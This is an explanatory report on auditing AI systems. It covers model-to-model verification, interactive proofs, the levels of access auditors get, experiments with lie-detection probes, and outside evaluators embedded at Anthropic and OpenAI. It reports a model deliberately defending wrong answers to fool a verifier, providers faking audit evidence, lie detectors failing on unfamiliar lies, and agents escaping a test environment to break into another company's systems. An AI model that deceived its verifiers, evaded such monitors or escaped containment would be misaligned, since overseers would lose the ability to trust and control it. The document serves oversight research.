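| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 41.4% | 37.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

On GPQA, acceptance was a useful signal for the first two pairs. Flash-Lite's verdicts were less useful, because most of the answers it didn't accept were right. Zhang and colleagues later reanalysed the GPQA records and got 93.5% and 51.1% for the Sonnet and Haiku pair, which changes the size of the difference but not the conclusion.

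A simpler method did at least as well. It asked Sonnet each GPQA question eight times and kept only the unanimous answers, which covered 72% of the questions and were right 91.5% of the time. This took eight model calls per question, compared with about three for the dialogue. The two methods catch different errors, though. Sonnet was unanimous but wrong on 12 questions, and a stricter version of the dialogue, which required at least one challenge, flagged eight of them. Answers that passed both tests covered 54% of the questions and were right 96.3% of the time.

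On Humanity's Last Exam, the answers that Haiku accepted were right less often than the others. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −13.9 to +0.1 percentage points, so Haiku's verdicts may have been uninformative rather than misleading. *Trust but Verify* suggests that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts were informative on the same questions, so the problem was the verifier rather than the exam. Newer models score far higher on this exam, so Haiku's result is a poor guide to how current verifiers would do on it. But any verifier can have the same problem on questions beyond its knowledge, and an auditor can't detect it from the verdicts alone. The auditor needs a set of questions with known answers to compare the accuracy of accepted answers with that of the others.

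An informative verdict can also be far from sound. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 110 (37%) of the 298 wrong answers that GPT-5.5 first gave, even though GPT-5.5 wasn't trying to deceive it.

In Zhang and colleagues' deception tests, Sonnet defended a wrong answer to every GPQA question, and Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 defences (6.1%). When Sonnet was also told that its verifier was a smaller model, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Haiku accepted a larger share of Sonnet's honest mistakes, 7 of 47 (15%). A likely reason is that honest mistakes fall on hard questions, where Haiku is also weak, while the deception tests included all the easy ones. If so, the 6.1% and 9.1% understate how often a deceptive model would succeed on hard questions.

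### When a person can verify without understanding the model

Zhang and colleagues' main result, from September 2026, gives conditions under which a person can rely on such questioning, even if the model chooses its replies to deceive. The claim must be definitely true or false and stay fixed during the review. Each check must have a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model replies. The person must carry out each check correctly with some known minimum probability *c*, even when the replies are confusing. For true claims to be accepted, an honest model must also supply what the check needs with some minimum probability *a*. Finally, the person must have time for enough checks.

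If *q* is the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly executed check, its chance of passing the check as the person actually performs it is at most

$$\bar q = 1-c\,(1-q).$$

The person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it after *n* passes, where *n* is large enough that *q̄*ⁿ ≤ δ. The person therefore accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whether or not the model is honest. The person accepts a true claim from an honest model with probability at least (*ac*)ⁿ.

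Here are the conditions applied to three questions, with δ = 0.05. The first two are Zhang and colleagues' own examples.

| Condition | Is this conference schedule free of conflicts? | Is this matrix product correct? | Would this applicant have defaulted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim definitely true or false | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, but nobody can observe it |
| Chance that one check exposes a false claim | At least 1/100 | At least 1/2 | Unknown |
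| Person's reliability on one check | 90%, assumed | About 99%, assumed | Unknown |
| Honest model's reliability | 100%, assumed | 99%, assumed | Unknown |
| Passes needed | 332 | 5 | Can't be calculated |

The schedule has ten sessions and 100 requirements, such as no speaker having two sessions at once. In each round, the organiser draws one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. A schedule with a single conflict fails only one draw in a hundred, so each pass is weak evidence. She would need 332 passes, more than the 20 rounds that Zhang and colleagues allow her. More time wouldn't help, because at 90% reliability she would almost certainly make a mistake in 332 checks and reject a good schedule. Even if she made only one mistake in a thousand, she would need 299 passes, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule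 would be only 74%. If she never makes mistakes, she can check all 100 requirements once.

The matrix question goes much better, thanks to a check that the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. Suppose the model claims that

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}.$$

The last entry should be 50. The verifier picks a random column of zeros and ones, say (0, 1), and multiplies the second matrix by it to get (6, 8), then multiplies the first matrix by that to get (22, 50). Multiplying the claimed product by (0, 1) gives (22, 51) instead, which exposes the error. The column (1, 0) would not have revealed the error. A random column exposes a wrong product with probability at least one half, wherever the errors are.

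Under Zhang and colleagues' assumptions, a person who runs five checks on matrices with 20 rows and columns would accept a wrong answer at most 3.3% of the time and a correct answer at least 91.1% of the time. Multiplying the matrices directly is an exact test, but they assume a person would do it correctly only 93.8% of the time, so they could accept a wrong answer up to 6.2% of the time, which is above the 5% target. This comparison depends on guesses about human effort, and direct multiplication would also meet the target if it were half as demanding as they assumed. The study had no human participants, so the real values are still unknown.

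The question of whether the applicant will default fails the second condition, because nobody knows how likely questions about their income, savings or job are to expose a wrong prediction.

### Tasks that depend on human judgement

A classical interactive proof may require unlimited computing power from an honest prover, which no real model has. In a doubly efficient proof, an honest prover needs only a feasible amount of computation, and the verifier needs far less. Such proofs already exist for many ordinary computations. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues extended them to computations that consult an oracle, an outside source such as a human expert or a database. They aim for the verifier to consult the oracle far less often than doing the whole task would require.

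In debate, an earlier approach, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. It works only if the models are equally able and one of them is truthful. Chen and colleagues use a single prover, although other researchers have shown that one prover can't work for every task. If the result depends on every answer from the oracle, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore require the task to be robust, meaning that its result stays the same even if a share ε of the oracle's answers is wrong.

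Suppose a bank wants its 10,000 refusal letters approved, and the rule is that an expert must find at least 95% of them clear. In the cheapest version of the protocol:

1. The bank's model lists the expert's verdict on every letter and commits to the list.
2. It proves cryptographically that the rule, applied to this list, gives approval.
3. The verifier draws 2/ε letters at random, asks the expert about each one, and rejects if any verdict differs from the list.

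If fewer than 90% of the letters are actually clear, the model must have falsified more than 5% of the verdicts. With ε = 0.05, the expert judges 40 letters instead of 10,000, and the verifier catches the model at least 87% of the time. A second batch of 40 raises this to 98%. The method resembles the rechecks of a model's average behaviour, but it can handle much more complicated rules, including ones where later questions depend on earlier answers. This version assumes that the prover can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give versions that hold against provers with unlimited computing power, but these require more work from the verifier.

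The honest prover has to predict every one of the expert's verdicts correctly. A model that predicted 98% of them correctly would still fail a batch of 40 more than half the time.

The robustness requirement is also a severe restriction. Chen and colleagues' motivating example is a long legal contract in which every passage has to be right. If the contract has 1,000 clauses, one changed verdict can change the result, so ε must be below 1/1,000 and the verifier would need more than 2,000 checks, which is more work than reading the contract. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by asking several people and taking the majority view, but that doesn't solve the problem here. With five people per clause, changing three of the 5,000 verdicts can still change the result, and the verifier would need more than 3,300 checks. Tasks that depend on a broad tally with a clear margin fit the requirement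 much better than tasks where one flaw can change the result.

Another of their protocols needs only one question to the oracle and no robustness, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial, a type of formula in which almost any tampering shows up at a random point. Nobody knows how to write human judgement in this form. A database can be converted into it, but each value of the polynomial may then depend on the whole database, so the verifier needs someone trustworthy to compute it.

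Chen and colleagues ran no experiments. Their verifier needs an exact description of the task, even if it can't carry the task out, and they leave tasks that nobody knows how to specify as an open problem. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives further proofs for robust tasks, but notes that efficient verification remains impossible for arbitrary oracle tasks even if dishonest provers have limited computing power.

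### Checking an answer without seeing the evidence

Sometimes the verifier isn't allowed to see the information an answer is based on. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, an AI system reads an employee's medical records and concludes that he is fit to work at heights. The employer wants to know that a physician would agree, but shouldn't see the records. In the second, a company has designed a drug molecule and wants to convince a partner that the molecule passes certain laboratory tests, without revealing its structure.

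They prove that no protocol can do this for every task, even if the verifier can run for longer than the original computation. In the drug example, a dishonest company could pick a molecule at random, invent passing results and otherwise follow the honest procedure. Unless the partner asks the laboratory about that molecule, it sees the same things it would see if the results were real, so it can detect the fraud only by learning which molecule it is. Adding a second model to debate the first doesn't help. The proof treats test results as independent random bits, so it doesn't rule out private checks for tests with a more predictable structure.

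Digital signatures remove the obstacle. The laboratory signs each result together with the question it answers. The company then proves in zero knowledge that it holds a molecule and a set of validly signed results that meet the requirements. The partner can check the proof quickly without contacting the laboratory or learning the molecule's structure. The method works for every task that uses an oracle, including the contract in which every clause has to be right.

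But the oracle has to answer and sign every question that comes up in the task. This takes little work when the oracle is a database running on trusted hardware. When it is a person, signatures save the verifier's time but not the expert's, because the expert still has to judge all 1,000 clauses of the contract. The 40 letters in the robust protocol do save the expert's time, because the model fills in the other 9,960 verdicts itself. The signer also sees every question, so the physician would learn whatever the questions reveal about the employee's records. And the employer has to trust the physician, because a signature shows who gave a judgement but not whether it was honest or correct.

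## How much access, data and computing power an auditor needs

The most direct way to help an auditor is to show it more of the model. Providers usually resist this because they have trade secrets and personal data to protect. A regulator therefore needs to know which kinds of access are worth insisting on, and when more queries or computing power would work just as well.

### Levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four main kinds of access:

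| Access | What the auditor gets | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any input the auditor submits | Test sets, manual attacks, automated searches by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal numbers, such as the probability of each possible next word | Searches guided by those numbers |
| White-box | Everything inside the model, including its weights, and the ability to train it further | Searches guided by gradients, study of the model's internal mechanisms, tests for dormant abilities |
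| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, training data, internal test results, details of how the model is deployed | Tracing a fault to the data or to a design decision |

For the bank's classifier, black-box access means seeing approvals and refusals. Grey-box access might add the score behind each decision, and white-box access would show all the classifier's trees. Outside-the-box access would include the records the vendor trained it on. A reviewer could have outside-the-box access without the other kinds, and so could read every document about the classifier without ever submitting an applicant to it.

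With what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, an auditor can run any analysis it likes on the model through an interface but can't copy the weights.

### The case against relying on outputs

Casper and colleagues argue that outputs alone are not enough for a rigorous audit, mainly because no auditor can try more than a tiny share of the possible inputs. Suppose the vendor has hidden a rule in the classifier that approves anyone with one particular combination of twelve facts. If each fact is true of half the applicants, independently of the others, one applicant in 4,096 fits the rule. The regulator has a 22% chance of including such a person among 1,000 random applicants, and even then the approval would look like any other. Someone who could read the classifier's trees could look for the rule directly.

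An auditor who can only submit queries also can't test the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter that blocks its answers. The model's own safeguards may be fragile. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which further training on a small number of harmful examples removed nearly all of a language model's safety measures. An auditor limited to queries can't run such experiments.

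Casper and colleagues also discuss misleading explanations and providers that behave well only on test cases they know. The loan regulator already faces both problems.

In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input-output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. To reduce the risk of leaks, they suggest restricted interfaces, secure rooms and the kinds of legal safeguards that auditors already work under in other industries.

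There is a strong case that more access allows more kinds of test. But a list of possible tests doesn't show how much each one improves an audit, which probably depends on what the auditor wants to find out. For example, an auditor can measure a parity gap from a model's outputs but would find it hard to discover a hidden rule that way.

### Measuring what each resource is worth

Goyal and colleagues measured this in November 2026 by building artificial auditors. Each auditor, which they call a probe, is a small neural network that receives some queries and whatever the target model reveals about its answers. They trained the probes on cases where they knew the truth and then tested them on new cases. They varied three resources:

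- Access started with the final answer, then added scores or word probabilities, and then added hidden layers one at a time, beginning with the layer nearest the output. (Hidden layers are the intermediate stages of a network's computation.)
- Data was the number of queries or, for language models, of recorded exchanges.
- Computing power was the number of adjustable parameters in the probe.

They trained probes with every combination of these resources, 64 times each, and drew contour lines through the combinations that did equally well. If a line runs from few queries and much access to many queries and little access, an auditor can substitute one resource for the other. If the lines run parallel to the access axis, extra access doesn't improve the audit.

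For two of the three tasks, the measure of success is the AUROC. This is the probability that the probe finds a randomly chosen dishonest answer more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.50 and a perfect detector scores 1. The effects of each resource were roughly as follows:

| Task | More access | More data | A bigger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap (fall in average error) | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.04 to 0.10, with a large enough probe | 0.02 to 0.10 |
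| Detecting substituted answers (rise in AUROC) | 0.19 from the answer alone to all hidden layers | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Little, beyond the smallest probes |
| Detecting lies (rise in AUROC) | 0.13 for one hidden layer, then at most 0.01 for each further layer | 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | At most 0.035 |

### Fairness gaps

For the fairness task, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data with five features, one of which was the person's group. They rewarded some classifiers during training for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it, so that the classifiers' demographic parity gaps would vary widely. A probe had to estimate a classifier's gap using 4 to 100 queries, half from each group.

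Access helped little because the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs. The auditor is limited by the number of outputs it has to average.

Computing power may matter in this task partly because of the method. A probe has to learn from examples how to estimate the gap between two groups' approval rates from queries, but a regulator that subtracts one rate from the other needs hardly any computing power. The probes were also trained on 1,155 classifiers whose gaps were known, a resource that the comparison doesn't vary. A real regulator won't have a thousand similar loan classifiers to train a probe on.

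### Substituted answers

The second task is the trick described earlier, in which the provider reports the model's response to a different but similar input. To hide that it refused an applicant, the bank would look for a very similar person whom the classifier approves about as confidently as it refused the applicant. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers.

A probe given only the final answer performed at chance (AUROC about 0.50), because the word "approved" doesn't show whether this classifier would have approved this applicant. The probe would have to learn the classifier itself to predict that.

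Access to the score behind the decision raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it is computed directly from the applicant's file and keeps details that later layers lose. If the bank supplies internal numbers computed from someone else's file, they won't quite match the applicant the auditor asked about.

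Even with these gains, the average is only about 0.69, counting probes that had very little data. With access, an auditor can in principle detect this kind of cheating, but not reliably.

### Lies told by language models

The third task used Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asks whether a statement is true, and hidden instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave the wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. The probe receives the question and the reply but not the instructions.

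The probes scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. Within the range tested, collecting more transcripts without using a hidden layer was not enough to reach 0.92.

How well extra data can substitute for access depends on the model, however. For Mistral, more data could make up for the missing hidden layers. Probes that read only the text of the replies scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, so full access added 0.21 on Mistral and 0.08 on Gemma. An access requirement based on tests of one model could therefore be too strict or too lax for the next.

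The comparison is also somewhat unfair to auditors who can't see the hidden layers. The probes for text-only access received a compressed count of the word fragments in the text, which is a poor basis for judging whether a statement is true. An auditor with a good reference library or a capable language model could probably catch many of these lies by looking up the facts. Goyal and colleagues say their results are lower bounds on what an auditor could achieve with given resources, and the bound for text-only access may be quite low.

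### Why lie detectors fail on new lies

An auditor rarely knows in advance what kind of lie a model might tell. Goyal and colleagues therefore took the trained probes and tried them, without any retraining, on lies that arise in other ways:

- A user reveals a harmful purpose, and the model falsely denies knowing the answer to the question.
- Under similar pressure, the model picks a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions.
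- The model claims the opposite of its established description of itself.

With the most data and full access, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds. At 0.67, the probe ranks a lie above an honest reply about two times in three. On the changed answers, probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. (Not every model had data for every kind of lie, so the average mixes somewhat different tests.)

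More data sometimes made this worse. Probes that used hidden layers did equally well on new lies up to about 560 transcripts and then got worse, even though they kept improving on the familiar lies. More access could also hurt. On the changed answers, probes did best with a summary of the word probabilities and slightly worse when they also had hidden layers.

The likely explanation is overfitting. A probe learns whatever separates lies from honest replies in its training data, and every lie in that data followed an instruction to lie. The hidden layers may carry traces of that instruction, even though the probe is never given the instruction itself. More transcripts let the probe learn those traces more precisely, but the traces don't help it detect lies told for other reasons. The summary of word probabilities contains only eight numbers, so it has less room for such traces.

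Goyal and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but one result fits it well. For Llama, performance dropped least on the false self-descriptions, and in that test too the instructions could tell the model to lie. An auditor should therefore test a lie detector on kinds of lie that its developers didn't use, because a score of 0.99 on familiar kinds is weak evidence that it will detect others.

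### How far these results carry

The classifiers in the first two tasks had five inputs and three small hidden layers. The bank's classifier has thirty inputs and no hidden layers, because it consists of decision trees. The nearest equivalent would be the output of each tree, but nobody knows whether that would help an auditor as much as hidden layers do.

The cheating in the second task also didn't adapt to the auditor. The simulated developer chose its substitute by looking at the final score, then handed over the substitute's real hidden layers. A developer that knew about the probe could choose a substitute whose layers also looked right, or make up the numbers. Goyal and colleagues expect several layers to be harder to fake than one answer, but they didn't test this. A developer could also run the right input through the wrong model, and the layers would still fit the applicant. Having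 the developer commit to one model addresses that problem without giving the auditor more access.

The level curves show the best of the 64 runs, picked by its results on the test data. An auditor with one attempt would probably do somewhat worse.

The study doesn't go beyond hidden layers to vary access to weights, training data or documents, which can matter a lot. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which a team with a language model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

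### Outside evaluators at AI companies

Much of the negotiation between evaluators and AI companies in late 2026 has been over access to documents, training records and conversations with staff. In July, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved, according to Goyal and colleagues.

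The researchers were also short of time and labour. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the volume of material forced them to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. One researcher said the agents' results were often incomplete, wrong or overconfident. More files would have been of limited use without more time or people to analyse them.

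In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that the company had begun giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced assessments with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

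On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published an assessment for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under terms that predated the new policy. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, which is outside-the-box access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the new terms at Anthropic. For OpenAI, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's conditions, and the blogger thezvi quotes Apollo's in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

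| Evaluation | What the evaluator can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | The company's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Its findings on risks, incidents and practices, without a veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
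| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring records and researchers | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety documents | A report on released models only; OpenAI may request redactions |

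Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR does. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report and needs approval to publish. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds its model architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but tries to share it when the stakes justify it.

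Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Unlike banks, Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Experts quoted by Reuters see this as a threat to the evaluators' independence.

The new access has already allowed a more detailed check. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) used a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This review and the October one covered different sections of the report, so comparing them doesn't show how much the extra access affected the conclusions.

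Anthropic had announced narrow redactions in October, but it could redact any non-public information from the November review. METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Readers can't check redacted evidence, but this disclosure tells them where they have to trust METR.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, which includes source code, training data and discussions with engineers, but each group gets only what its task requires. METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than METR had proposed. Goodfire will study the internals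 of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports critics' complaints that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that Apollo can talk freely only to pre-approved employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

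Restrictions on conversations also affect what Apollo can publish. If an employee tells Apollo about a problem, Apollo can report it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

The study by Goyal and colleagues can't show whether any of these evaluators has enough access, because most of them rely on transcripts, training records and documents rather than hidden layers. A more basic problem is that OpenAI selects much of the evidence. If it chooses which checkpoints and employees an assessor sees, a favourable report is good evidence only about those. Transluce's six-week pilot, due to start in early December, partly guards against this. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the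 refusals affected its conclusions.
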